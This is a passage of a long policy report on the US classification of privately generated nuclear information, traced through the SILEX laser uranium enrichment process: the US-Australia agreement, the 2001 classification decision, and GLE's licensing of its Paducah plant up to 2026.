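The teacher would find it almost impossible to follow the rules for provisional secrecy in full, because they assume an office with cleared staff and secure storage, and she has neither. While a decision is pending, the rules call for protecting the matter at least as Secret Restricted Data. Its holder must date it, label it as a draft or working paper, and mark every page with the highest classification it might need. If an official classifier can find no guidance, a designated manager in the agency sends the document to the Director, who has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers it and 90 days to report the result of an initial determination, but no deadline applies to the Secretary's decision on the teacher's notebook.

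### Persons "in the United States"

The rules are also inconsistent about inventors abroad. Section 1045.45(a), which lists officials' responsibilities, requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide whether information privately generated "by persons in the United States" is Restricted Data. Section 1045.90 has no geographical limit, and neither did the 1997 rule, under which DOE classified the work of a company in Sydney.

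If the words in section 1045.45(a) limited the power to classify, the Secretary could no longer classify another Sydney company's information, as happened to Silex in 2001. That would have been a large change, and DOE gave no sign of intending one. In its explanation, DOE listed the substantive changes to section 1045.45 without mentioning these words, and said it revised the section on private information for clarity.

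The two provisions can be reconciled by reading one as a duty and the other as a power. The Secretary or the deputy "must" decide on private information generated in the United States, whereas DOE "may" classify private information wherever it comes from. On this reading, the reference to the United States limits only the Secretary's duty to decide, and a foreign inventor could not insist on a decision.

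The rules on foreign nuclear programmes also suggest that Restricted Data can originate abroad. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence may move information about another country's nuclear programme into a separate category that intelligence agencies can share more easily. This procedure applies only to information that is already Restricted Data, so it would make little sense if Restricted Data excluded information originating abroad. The United States would still need the Australian government's cooperation to enforce secrecy in Australia.

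### Questions, challenges and proposals

An inventor who is unsure about an idea can write to the Director of the Office of Classification. Anyone may ask about DOE's classification policies and procedures, and the Director must make every effort to reply within 60 days. The rules protect people who ask from retribution. However, this provision covers questions about policy and gives an ordinary postal address. If the teacher described her method in the letter, she might be mailing Restricted Data, so she would do better to ask first how to submit it.

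Section 1045.125 requires anyone who generates or possesses material that potentially contains Restricted Data to have DOE review it before public release. This is hard to reconcile with the House Committee on Government Operations' 1980 conclusion that the government could not require this of private citizens.

DOE seems to have written the review requirement mainly for people who already work with government secrets, judging by the penalties for ignoring it. Misclassifying information can lead to civil or criminal penalties, but other violations of Part 1045 may be grounds only for administrative sanctions, such as reprimand, suspension or termination. DOE cannot suspend someone who doesn't do such work, such as a schoolteacher, whose legal risk comes instead from the Act's criminal provisions.

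After DOE classifies the notebook, she could try to challenge the decision. The rules encourage anyone "with access" to Restricted Data to challenge classifications they think improper. A challenger may go directly to the Director at any time, or begin with an agency, which has 60 days to respond. If the agency has not answered within 180 days, or the challenger is not satisfied with its answer, they may appeal to the Director and then to the head of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security.

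This process probably would not help the teacher. She knows what is in her own notebook, but "access" may mean authorised access, which she lacks. DOE replaced the older term "authorized holder" with "person with access" in 2018, which helps her argument a little. The larger difficulty is that both officials who hear appeals rank below the Secretary. The text does not exempt the Secretary's decisions from challenge, but a subordinate seems very unlikely to overturn one. An interagency panel hears appeals over National Security Information, but the rules exclude Restricted Data from its review.

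Anyone who believes that information should not be classified may submit a declassification proposal, so the question of access does not arise. The proposal must be in writing and describe the information, and it may give reasons. Officials then apply the same seven criteria as in the original decision, so a proposal is most likely to succeed when circumstances have changed, for example because other scientists have published the same idea. Even then, under section 1045.60, unauthorised disclosure does not itself declassify information, although DOE will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. DOE has no deadline for answering a proposal.

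### Compensation

The sections of Part 1045 on privately generated information do not provide for compensation. They require DOE's public notice to protect the private party's interests, but this requirement applies only to what the notice reveals and does not cover lost sales or investment.

Inventors who apply for a patent do have a legal claim to compensation. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the owner of an application under a secrecy order can ask the responsible agency to pay for the damage the order causes. The Department of Energy lists the relevant section of that Act among the legal authorities for Part 782, its rules on patent and copyright claims. The Atomic Energy Act's compensation board had a discouraging record up to 1980, with only a single settlement over a secrecy order.

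An inventor who keeps a process as a trade secret cannot use this route, because she has no patent application on which the government could impose a secrecy order. She would have to argue that classification took her property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff avoided provoking that argument in 1964. The government could answer that she still owns the process and that DOE has restricted only whom she may tell about it. That answer would be convincing if she could still license the process to companies with the necessary clearances, but much weaker if secrecy left her with no customers.

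The pending proposal on expiry dates would also affect patent claims. It would end Part 782, which contains DOE's rules for handling those claims, after one year unless the Secretary extended it. The rules for classifying private inventions, in Part 1045, would stay in force for five years. If Part 782 expired, the statute would still provide the right to claim.

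## How the United States and Australia brought SILEX under control, 1992 to 2001

Silex Systems began developing its uranium process in 1992, before DOE's rule on private inventions existed. Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve, who invented the process, worked at Lucas Heights, a nuclear research site south of Sydney. According to Silex, their team first tried lasers on chlorine, molybdenum, carbon, oxygen and silicon, and turned increasingly to uranium because it was the largest single market for separated isotopes.

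The customers in that market were abroad. Australia has about a third of the world's uranium, but Silex says the country permits no processing beyond uranium oxide, the "yellowcake" that its mines export. In 1996 the company made a deal with the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a major supplier of nuclear fuel. According to DOE's notice in the Federal Register (2001), USEC bought the rights to evaluate and further develop the process. Carts-Powell (2000) reported in *Laser-Based Uranium Enrichment Work Reaches Milestone, Gains Further Funding* that USEC's commercial rights were exclusive and that USEC paid as the research progressed. Silex had just reached a milestone, for which USEC would pay $2.5 million in February 2000 and another $0.25 million that spring.

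This money complicates the description of SILEX as a private invention. USEC paid about $29 million over several years and the Australian government contributed $2,376,300, according to *Clandestine project threatens nuclear non-proliferation*, an article in the left-wing Australian newspaper *Green Left* that drew on Greenpeace's research. USEC was a US government corporation when it made the deal and became a private company only in 1998. DOE nevertheless treated the information as privately generated. That seems right for the original invention, which came before the deal, but less clearly right for any improvements Silex made with USEC's money before 1998.

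### Australian controls

Silex's laboratory was in Sydney, so Australian law governed it first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987 requires a permit to possess nuclear material or "associated items", meaning associated material, equipment and technology. *Output 1.1*, an account of the permit system by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, explains that permits let the government control items that could pose proliferation risks and help it meet its reporting duties under nuclear agreements.

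The Australian Government's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987* (2015 compilation) makes it an offence to possess an associated item without a permit, to communicate information without authority, or to fail to keep associated technology secure. Parliament appears to have added the last offence after 1987, judging by its section number, 25A, so it may not have applied to Silex in 2001.

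The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), which administers the Act, had seven professional staff working on nuclear issues in 2000. Its *Annual Report 1999-2000* (2000) says that ASNO would have to classify SILEX as associated technology if the process proved practicable for enriching nuclear material, or if its details might be useful to other people working on enrichment. Under the second condition, even a process that failed commercially could come under control.

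ASNO's use of "classified" here differs from the American legal meaning. ASNO meant placing the technology in a legal category that only authorised people may access, which officials do after assessing the technology. Under the American born-classified doctrine, an enrichment method is Restricted Data before any official has heard of it.

ASNO protected SILEX before finishing its assessment. By mid-2000 it had introduced security measures against unauthorised access, and its inspectors were regularly checking how Silex guarded potentially sensitive information. The legal basis for these early measures is unclear, because the permit system applies to technology that already has the status. But Silex had good reason to cooperate, because it needed the government's help to send the process to USEC.

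The date Australia formally took control is also a little uncertain. In mid-2000 ASNO expected to classify the process as associated technology soon. ASNO's *The Year in Review*, part of the same annual report, adds that the office was working closely with US authorities to evaluate the project's status. Silex then received an authority to communicate information on 8 November 2000, according to a later gazette notice from ASNO (2015). Such authorities cover information contained in associated technology, and there were only 17 in Australia that June. At least part of SILEX had therefore probably become associated technology by November, seven months before the American decision. ASNO's *Annex B Associated Items within Australia*, an inventory for 30 June 2001, lists SILEX equipment along with two research reactors and some dismantled centrifuge components.

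However, Silex says that the United States and Australia both officially classified the technology in June 2001. The dates may refer to different actions. Australia could have brought SILEX into its permit system in 2000 and then, in 2001, given it a security classification to match the American one. Either way, Australia was restricting access to the process under its own law before the Secretary of Energy made any decision about it.

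### Why the two governments needed a new agreement

Australian permits could protect the process in Sydney, but USEC wanted to develop it in the United States. The two countries had signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1979. President Clinton (1999) explained in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer Agreement* that the 1979 agreement did not permit either country to send the other Restricted Data or "sensitive nuclear technology" without an amendment or a separate agreement. Sensitive nuclear technology is unpublished information, other than Restricted Data, that is important to building or running an enrichment plant or a similar facility.

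Clinton was concerned about information going to Australia. If American engineers improved the process, their results might be Restricted Data, and the engineers would have had no lawful way to share them with the inventors. ASNO was more concerned about information leaving Australia, and wanted a binding promise that the United States would use SILEX only for peaceful purposes.

The new agreement had to meet the conditions in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear cooperation with other countries. On 25 October 1999, in *Memorandum on the Proposed Australia-United States Agreement on Technology*, Clinton (1999) formally determined, as the law requires, that the agreement would promote the common defence and security and not put them at unreasonable risk. Three days later, the Australian ambassador, Andrew Peacock, and a State Department official, Richard Stratford, signed the *Agreement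 for Cooperation between Australia and the United States of America* (1999) in Washington. Clinton sent it to Congress on 3 November for consecutive reviews of 30 and 60 days.

In May 2000 Australia gave the agreement a place in its domestic law through the Australian Government's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Amendment Regulations 2000 (No. 2)* (2000), which made it a "prescribed international agreement" under the Safeguards Act. It entered into force on 24 May. (Silex's website gives May 2000 as the date of signature, which confuses the two events.)

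### What the agreement allows and forbids

The agreement covers one process, which it defines as the one that Silex invented and developed "in conjunction with" USEC. Each country may send the other Restricted Data and sensitive nuclear technology about SILEX, as well as enrichment facilities and their essential components. They can share information in reports or computer programs, at conferences, or through staff visits to each other's laboratories. Before each transfer of information, the supplying government must notify the other of the information's status. The receiving government must confirm that it will treat the information as subject to the agreement.

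Neither country may use what it receives under the agreement for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for any military purpose. They may not use SILEX to enrich uranium to 20 per cent or more unless both agree. They also may not pass the technology to unauthorised people or, without the other's consent, transfer it beyond their own territory. Cooperation in Australia is limited to research and development, and building an enrichment plant there would require amending the agreement. Clinton told Congress that he would treat such an amendment as a new agreement, which Congress would have to review.

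The military ban mattered mainly to the United States, which had nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships. Clinton acknowledged that the country could not use uranium from a SILEX plant in either, or to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. DOE would therefore have to keep other enrichment technologies available for military needs. The government gave up any military use of the process less than two years before classifying parts of it as Restricted Data. Classification still made sense, because enrichment processes are classified partly to keep other countries from using them to make weapons.

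Australia also gained some control over fuel produced in the United States. ASNO's *Output B Bilateral Safeguards*, from its 2000-2001 annual report, explains that uranium enriched with SILEX would be subject to the same requirements as uranium exported from Australia, presumably even if the ore came from Canada. The United States could send low enriched uranium from a SILEX plant to Canada, Egypt, the countries of the European Atomic Energy Community, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, which were on an approved list.

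The rules on secrecy are strictest for Restricted Data:

| | Restricted Data | Sensitive nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have access | People with a security clearance, after an investigation | People who need it for lawful and authorised purposes and acknowledge their responsibilities |
| How to send it | Through approved channels in double wrapping, or encrypted | By any method that reasonably protects confidentiality |
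| Marking | Restricted Data markings on all information | No marking specified |

A country that receives either kind of information must protect it at least as well as the sender does, and must report any loss immediately. The sender may decide which categories of people in the other country can see it. Officials from each side may visit the other to check its security. If one government breaks the main rules, the other can stop cooperating and demand its information and equipment back, but it must pay fair market value for them.

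The table shows why the American decision still mattered after the agreement was in force. SILEX information that was not Restricted Data would have been protected as sensitive nuclear technology, but under looser rules. The two categories were hard to separate because the agreement's definition of Restricted Data, taken almost word for word from the Atomic Energy Act, includes "all data" on producing special nuclear material. Read literally, that definition would leave nothing important about SILEX for the looser category. The governments evidently wanted a more practical division, because they went on to write a joint classification guide.

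The agreement runs for 30 years, to May 2030. GLE hopes to start production in Kentucky by the end of that year, so its first fuel might come a few months after the initial term ends. The governments can extend the agreement. Even if they don't, the articles on confidentiality, peaceful use and safeguards will stay in effect for as long as either country holds technology or material subject to them.

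### The decision of June 2001

In September 2000 the two governments set up detailed security arrangements for transferring classified SILEX technology. In May 2001 they revised these arrangements and finished the joint classification guide, so that both countries would protect the process to an equivalent standard. DOE issued its notice on 19 June and published it on 26 June. The American decision therefore seems to have come near the end of negotiations that began in 1999 or earlier.

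That history helps to explain why a DOE official used the word "non-adversarial" when speaking to Secrecy News. The newsletter gives no further explanation, but the official probably meant that DOE had reached the decision with the companies' cooperation, rather than by ordering unwilling inventors to be silent. The agreement had mentioned Restricted Data about SILEX since October 1999, so the decision cannot have surprised Silex or USEC.

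Silex had commercial reasons to cooperate. USEC held exclusive rights to the process and was paying for the research, and Silex had no market at home. If Silex had fought classification, it might have lost USEC as a customer. It could not easily have offered the process to another country, because it needed the Australian government's permission to export it. Accepting classification gave Silex a lawful way to exchange results with American engineers.

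Secrecy was also less of a burden for Silex than it would be for an academic scientist, because a company doesn't usually want to publish the details of a valuable process. It ordinarily protects them through contracts, and sues if someone breaks one. Once the details are Restricted Data, someone who leaks them may face criminal charges, so the government in effect helps guard the company's trade secrets. But the company can no longer decide for itself whom to tell, which matters most when it wants to find a new partner.

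But the companies' cooperation does not show that DOE could have compelled them. DOE had more power over USEC, an American company, than over inventors in Sydney. It needed the help of Australia, which could prosecute the inventors under its own statute. Nobody went to court, just as nobody had when companies gave up their centrifuge research in the 1960s, so no judge had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act applies to a private invention.

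### Conflicting dates

Some accounts date the American classification to 1996. *Laser Isotope Separation* (2006), an article in the trade magazine Laser Focus World, attributes that date to Greenpeace. Its source is apparently *Secrets, lies and uranium enrichment* (2004), a Greenpeace campaign document about the work at Lucas Heights. Global Laser Enrichment's company history, *The Evolution of Laser Enrichment and Formation of GLE*, mentions the classification under the year 2000.

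The official notice is much better evidence for the 2001 date, and earlier documents support that date. When Peacock and Stratford signed the agreement, they also exchanged notes about information that Australia had sent to the United States before the agreement took effect. The agreement would also cover any of this information that the two governments "subsequently" determined to be Restricted Data or sensitive nuclear technology. They would have had less need for this provision if DOE had classified the process three years earlier. ASNO was also still evaluating the project's status with American officials in 2000.

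The 1996 date may come from confusing the classification with the USEC deal, which DOE's notice mentions just before it describes the classified information. DOE officials may have informally treated some SILEX information as sensitive from 1996, when USEC's specialists began to learn about it, but the formal decision that DOE announced dates from 2001. GLE's history mentions the classification in its entry for 2000, but that entry is unreliable on dates because it describes the signing of the agreement, which took place in 1999.

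Under the born-classified doctrine, parts of SILEX would have been Restricted Data before any formal decision. The wording of the exchanged notes does not show whether they were, since governments can "determine" that information has a status it already had.

Silex demonstrated the process to USEC's specialists in the first phase of their deal. If it did so before May 2000, the new agreement did not yet protect the information it shared. The notes later brought that information under the agreement, so the governments did not have to decide what its status had been at the time. However, the notes apply only to information from Australia. Restricted Data sent from the United States to Australia would not have been covered, because the 1979 agreement did not permit its transfer.

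### Was SILEX the only case?

Steven Aftergood, who wrote Secrecy News for FAS, initially claimed only that SILEX was the first such case in more than twenty years. In a later issue he called it "the first and only time" the government had used this authority. He corrected the second claim in Secrecy News after hearing about the vapour-laser process and KMS Fusion.

People still repeat the stronger claim despite his correction. GLE's history still calls SILEX "the only privately-owned technology classified under US law", and Laser Focus World quoted Greenpeace as saying that the classification was the first in history.

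Those claims are almost certainly wrong. The two cases that DOE officials recalled cast doubt on them, but the 76 private patent applications that DOE had under secrecy orders in 1979 are stronger evidence. Some of those applications may have relied on government information, but it is hard to believe that all 76 did. GLE's claim is weaker still, because it is about who owns the technology rather than where the information came from, and private parties owned all 76 applications.

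Even Aftergood's first version may be too strong, because some of the secrecy orders in force in 1979 probably continued well into the 1980s, and DOE may have added others. The undated vapour-laser process might also date from those years. His statement is easier to defend if it refers only to cases the public could have known about.

SILEX was exceptional because DOE announced the classification publicly. According to Secrecy News, the announcement was the first Federal Register notice under the rule that DOE had adopted in 1997. Before that rule, DOE could classify a private invention and tell only the inventor, so outsiders cannot count the earlier cases.

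### What DOE left out of the notice

The notice takes up less than a column of the Federal Register. DOE did not say in it which "certain elements" of SILEX the Secretary had classified, at what level, or under which of its criteria. Officials did give Secrecy News a general reason, which was that the process could help someone enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power stations.

DOE had a good case for not identifying the secret elements, because a list of them would point a competitor or a hostile government to the parts that make a new enrichment process work. The 1997 rule required DOE to protect national security in the notice, and a vague description was the obvious way to do it.

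Some other omissions are harder to justify on those grounds. The notice does not say when the Secretary made the decision, only when Joseph Mahaley, an acting security official, announced it. It does not mention any controls that Australia had imposed, or the agreement with Australia, which Clinton had publicly described to Congress. It also does not say that the companies had accepted the decision. Someone who read only the notice could easily have thought that the United States had unilaterally seized control of a foreign company's invention.

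DOE also gave no guidance to people who already knew something about the process. By 2001 these might have included engineers who had left Silex or USEC, or investors who had seen a technical presentation. Anyone who had learned a classified element before the notice could not tell from the notice whether they now had to keep that element secret. The companies could presumably have asked their governments, which had the joint guide.

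An independent inventor had no such help. If the chemistry teacher had been working on her own laser method in June 2001, she would have learned from the notice that some ideas in the field were now officially secret, but not whether hers was one of them. Describing her method to a patent lawyer for advice might itself have been an unlawful disclosure.

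## Building a business on a classified process, 2001 to 2026

Within two years of the Secretary's decision, Silex lost its American partner, USEC, which gave up its rights to SILEX in 2003 to concentrate on gas centrifuges. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), its hearing notice for the Kentucky plant, lists USEC's centrifuge project in Piketon, Ohio, among five earlier enrichment cases. Secrecy was probably not why USEC left, because important details of American centrifuges are also Restricted Data.

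But classification did make USEC harder to replace, because Silex could show the secret parts of its process only to people with security clearances. General Electric (GE), which already had a nuclear fuel factory in Wilmington, North Carolina, was one of the few companies that could easily meet that requirement. Silex signed an agreement with GE in 2006.

Global Laser Enrichment's *History* dates the company (GLE) from the following year, when General Electric combined its nuclear business with Hitachi's. In July 2007 GE-Hitachi asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to let it do research on laser enrichment at the Wilmington factory, and the NRC agreed in May 2008. Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, bought 24 per cent of GLE that year. The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*, a history of the project up to 2020, lists General Electric's share as 51 per cent and Hitachi's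 as 25 per cent. Silex still owned the technology but had no shares in the company developing it.

### What a company must do to hold Restricted Data

A company that holds Restricted Data needs approval for its buildings as well as its staff. GLE's prototype, the test loop, started up in 2010 inside the Wilmington factory. GLE has an NRC facility security clearance for the test loop, which covers only that site and allows the company to keep classified documents and equipment there.

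GLE ran into this limit when it wanted a new headquarters about six miles away. In September 2023 it asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to extend its classified computer network to the building. Without that permission, GLE could not have done classified work at its headquarters. It also needed a separate security clearance for the building, and the NRC had to approve changes to GLE's plans for handling and transporting classified matter. In *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC.; New Headquarters; Environmental Assessment*, published in May 2024, NRC staff considered whether the computer systems would affect water, traffic, noise, historic sites and endangered species, and found no significant effects.

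A company with an unclassified process could have connected the two buildings without asking for permission. GLE waited more than seven months for the environmental assessment alone. This delay was a burden of classification, though a modest one for a company planning a $1.76 billion plant.

Staff who need to see classified information must likewise have a clearance at the right level, so Global Laser Enrichment can't immediately put a newly hired engineer to work on the secret parts of the process. Its *License Application for the Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility* (2025) also provides for a security manager to protect the site, its information and its computer networks. The manager needs either a degree and five years of security experience or a high school diploma and eight years.

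Silex is a listed company, and much of its value depends on a process whose classified parts its investors aren't allowed to examine. GLE's company history describes the first phase of testing, which ended in 2013, as "technology validation" but gives no figures for how well the process performed, so investors can't tell from it how much cheaper the process might be than a centrifuge. Some of this reticence may be ordinary commercial caution, but Silex would need official permission to release any classified figures, even if it needed them to win over investors.

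Investors can still follow what governments do. Freedom Bunker's *NRC Clears GLE's Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early* (2026) reports that Silex's shares lost a third of their value in one day in January 2026, just after DOE awarded $900 million each to three rival enrichment companies, Centrus, General Matter and Orano, and $28 million to GLE. The shares later rose on news of the Kentucky licence but were still down more than 60 per cent for the year. The small award was a commercial setback, and the account does not connect it with classification.

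### The Wilmington licence and the sale of GLE

GLE first applied for a licence for a full-scale plant on 26 June 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted it on 25 September 2012, which allowed GLE to enrich uranium to 8 per cent at a plant beside the Wilmington factory, according to the agency's *NRC Issues License to GE-Hitachi for Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant*. Reuters reported, citing the US Energy Information Administration, that the technology could supply half the enriched uranium American reactors used each year. The NRC considered the risk of nuclear proliferation outside its responsibilities, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S. regulators issue license to GE-Hitachi for laser enrichment plant* (2012).

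GLE never built the plant. It blames a downturn in the nuclear fuel market and a worldwide surplus of enrichment capacity. In April 2016 General Electric and Hitachi said they wanted to leave GLE because of changed business priorities and difficult market conditions. By 2013 GLE had a licence, a working prototype and owners who could handle classified information, but too few customers wanted more enrichment, so secrecy does not explain the failure well.

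Secrecy may have done more harm when the owners tried to sell. Silex looked for investors to take over the GE-Hitachi share, and at one point announced it was abandoning its own plan to buy a majority. By December 2020 GLE had told the NRC that it was shutting down operations and preparing its materials for storage, transfer or disposal. Silex and Cameco, which both already had a stake in the process, eventually bought the share. Outside companies would have needed cleared engineers just to judge what they were buying, which may have put some off. But with so much spare enrichment capacity worldwide, they might have stayed away from an unclassified process too.

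GE-Hitachi agreed to the sale in 2019, but the parties did not complete it until early 2021, after the US government approved it. Silex took 51 per cent of GLE, and Cameco increased its share to 49 per cent. GLE gave up the Wilmington licence on 5 January 2021 as part of the transfer, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*. The licence had taken 39 months to obtain. GLE kept the test loop and continued to run it inside the factory, under the factory's licence for nuclear material.

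The sale left two foreign companies in control of an American business that holds Restricted Data. The law does not set a fixed limit on how much of such a plant foreigners may own. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in its hearing notice, it must find that granting the licence would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". GLE also has to satisfy security officials about foreign ownership, control or influence, usually by keeping its foreign owners from seeing classified information without government authorisation.

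The 1999 agreement gives Silex a way to receive such information in Australia. Cameco is Canadian, and the agreement does not give Canada access. So Cameco can own almost half of GLE, and buy everything the plant produces, without any right to see how the process works. Cameco also has an option to buy another 26 per cent of GLE from Silex at fair market value, which would bring its share to 75 per cent. It would presumably need government approval to use the option, as the buyers did in 2021.

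### Licensing a process the public may not see

GLE sent the NRC the main part of its application for the Kentucky plant on 27 June 2025. The first chapter is supposed to describe the site, the enrichment process and the company's finances, but the public version omits nearly all of its 47 pages, including the table of contents. The glossary is much more complete.

Not everything missing is necessarily Restricted Data. Companies may ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets, and the NRC also protects details that could help someone attack a plant or steal nuclear material. Its hearing notice set different conditions for each kind of information:

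| Information | What a member of the public needed to see it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive but unclassified, such as trade secrets | An interest that the licence could harm, and an explanation of why the public version was not enough |
| Safeguards Information, which concerns the protection of nuclear plants and materials | Such an interest, a need to know, relevant technical competence, fingerprints, a background check and a $369 fee |
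| Restricted Data and National Security Information | A need for access, a security clearance at the right level, and an NRC-approved place to read and store the material |

Suppose the chemistry teacher lived near Paducah and feared that a step in the process could release a dangerous gas. She would have had 60 days from the notice, published on 6 March 2026, to ask for a hearing and set out her objections. If the step was classified, she, her lawyer and any expert witness would each have needed a clearance to examine it, and a clearance investigation can easily take longer than 60 days. The NRC accepts late objections for good cause, but she would have had to persuade a judge that waiting for a clearance was good cause.

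The same clearance rules applied to objectors, GLE's witnesses and lawyers, and the NRC's staff. But the rules were a much greater burden on objectors, because GLE already had employees with clearances and approved buildings.

The teacher also could not have used the hearing to argue that the secret step should be public. Officials at the NRC and DOE decide what is classified, and the hearing judges could not reconsider those decisions. The officials work from a joint classification guide to SILEX that is itself classified as Secret Restricted Data, so an objector without a clearance could not read the rules for deciding what is secret.

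In *GE-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment LLC; (GLE Commercial Facility)* (2010), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also established procedures for access to sensitive information in the Wilmington case. These procedures give a determined objector a way to see the information, but they can't make it available to the general public.

The main substitute for public scrutiny is a hearing that the law requires even if nobody objects. Three administrative judges on a Licensing Board check whether the application contains enough information and whether the NRC's staff reviewed it adequately, without repeating the review themselves. GLE and the NRC staff are the only parties, although state, local and tribal governments may send written statements. The judges can consider classified evidence, so at least one group outside the licensing staff can check work that the public cannot.

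On 13 July 2026, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Request to Commission* (2026), the judges asked for an adviser on classification so that they could discuss the laser process "as openly and transparently as practicable" without disclosing Restricted Data. A judge could reveal a classified detail by asking the wrong question in an open session or explaining a decision too fully.

The public could learn much more about the plant's effects on its surroundings than about the machines inside it. The NRC published an environmental impact statement of more than 200 pages, which found that the largest effects, on surface water, ecology, transport and the local economy and community, would be small to moderate. The NRC received dozens of public comments, many of them critical, but made only minor clarifications, according to WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for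 Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site*.

### The Kentucky challenge

Local residents and the Kentucky Resources Council, a non-profit environmental law firm, tried to stop the licence. WKMS first described their case as a challenge before the NRC, but later called it a lawsuit. The NRC dismissed the challenge in July 2026. The Council appealed, and the NRC dismissed the appeal in October, when it issued the final environmental statement.

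The challengers made two main arguments. They questioned the legality of a 2016 deal in which DOE agreed to sell GLE depleted uranium from the old enrichment plant at Paducah. They also argued that the NRC had not used enough data from the site itself in its environmental review, which might violate the National Environmental Policy Act. (WKMS describes the depleted uranium as spent nuclear fuel, which is a mistake. It is what remains after enrichment, and is far less radioactive than used reactor fuel.)

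Residents had complained more generally about a lack of transparency, but neither of these arguments depended on seeing the secret process. The dismissal did not settle whether the NRC can give a fair hearing to someone whose objection does depend on Restricted Data. A federal court might have to decide that. In October, the Council had not said whether it would take the matter further.

The final stage went quickly. Nuclear News' *GLE and Silex announce final EIS for Paducah enrichment facility* (2026) appeared on 27 October, and GLE had its licence less than five weeks later. The law requires the Licensing Board to finish its hearing before the NRC issues a licence. The NRC's notice had allowed the judges three months from the staff's written testimony, but they apparently needed much less. The public has few means of checking whether the decision was careful as well as fast.

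### The licence of 30 November 2026

The NRC issued the licence 17 months after GLE submitted the main application, less than half the time it had taken to license the Wilmington plant. It had let GLE wait until March 2026 to submit its plan for protecting classified matter, so that the rest of the review could begin. Secrecy evidently does not have to slow licensing, though the NRC's earlier review of a SILEX plant and the government's eagerness to expand the country's nuclear industry probably helped.

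The hearing notice confirms that GLE applied to enrich uranium to no more than 8 per cent. The capacity of 6 million SWU a year, which Fakti and Freedom Bunker both report, is easier to picture as a number of reactors. A large reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fresh enriched uranium a year, and producing each kilogram takes about 7 SWU:

- 20,000 kilograms × 7 SWU = 140,000 SWU per reactor each year
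- 6,000,000 SWU ÷ 140,000 SWU = about 43 reactors

That is a little under half of the roughly 94 power reactors in the United States. When the plant opens, however, GLE plans to start with the depleted uranium from the 2016 deal and enrich it only to the level of natural uranium. Another plant would then have to enrich most of it again before reactors could use it.

Fakti gives the plant's other limit as 2,000 tonnes of uranium a year, which probably refers to this natural-grade product. Making a year's fuel for one reactor takes about 180 tonnes of natural uranium, so 2,000 tonnes would supply about 11 reactors. GLE expects the supply of depleted uranium to last 30 to 40 years. WKMS's reports put that supply at 200,000 tonnes, and the NRC's project history puts it at 300,000. Both could be right, because 300,000 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride contain about 200,000 tonnes of uranium.

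GLE started clearing the site in late November 2026 and plans to begin construction in 2027, but its owners have not yet made a final investment decision. In an earlier enrichment case, the NRC did not let construction begin until the owners had put in at least 30 per cent of the cost, secured firm commitments for the rest, and signed long-term contracts at prices that would cover costs and provide a return. If the NRC applied the same terms in Kentucky, GLE's owners would have to put in about $528 million. As with any enrichment plant, lenders would also have to follow NRC rules on taking the equipment as security.

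Kentucky and McCracken County have offered GLE incentives that could be worth nearly $100 million, and in September 2026 Cameco agreed to buy the plant's entire output. But Cameco will pay the average price it receives under its own long-term contracts, less its selling costs, so GLE's income will depend on the uranium market. A fall in that market ended the Wilmington project even though GLE had a licence, and another could end this one.

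## Whether secrecy slowed the spread of laser enrichment

DOE classified parts of SILEX because the process could help someone enrich uranium for weapons. Whether secrecy reduced that danger depends on whether the classified details stayed secret, whether other countries pursued laser enrichment without them, and whether those countries would have got further if DOE had classified nothing. There is reasonable public evidence on the first two points but much less on the third, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the Secretary's decision.

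### What outsiders worked out

Apparently no theft or leak of SILEX's classified details has become public. According to *SILEX*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, scientists understand the physics of laser separation well, but Silex keeps tight control of the engineering. The commentary was written after GLE's 2025 demonstration, so by its account the details had stayed secret for more than two decades.

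The general workings of the process were never as well hidden. In August 2007 FAS drew attention to a paper by John Lyman of Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of DOE's weapons laboratories. Judging by its number and title, Lyman wrote it in 2005 to estimate how much separation SILEX could achieve. He used only unclassified information. A government scientist could evidently write in public about the performance of SILEX even though part of the process was Restricted Data.

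Ryan Snyder, a physicist at Princeton University, went further in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (2016). He modelled a single enrichment unit from basic physics and some plausible assumptions, then worked out how a government might combine such units into a plant that could make material for at least one weapon a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016) summarised the article and said only that SILEX "may be based on such a mechanism", and classification bars the people who know whether Snyder was right from saying so.

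Classification can stop people from passing on a secret but can't stop others from working it out, and work like Snyder's is evidence of this limit. If one academic could produce a plausible model, a national laboratory could presumably do the same, then build and test the machine. Published work may also understate what outsiders can do, since scientists who think they have found something dangerous may not publish it, or may ask DOE first.

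Aftergood (2012), in *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department*, reported that DOE declassified historical data on American gas centrifuges in 2008, partly because of independent research by R. Scott Kemp, now at MIT. Kemp asked DOE for approval and received it before he published the data. DOE said the information was not widely known, so in this case an outsider's work helped end the secrecy before the information became common knowledge.

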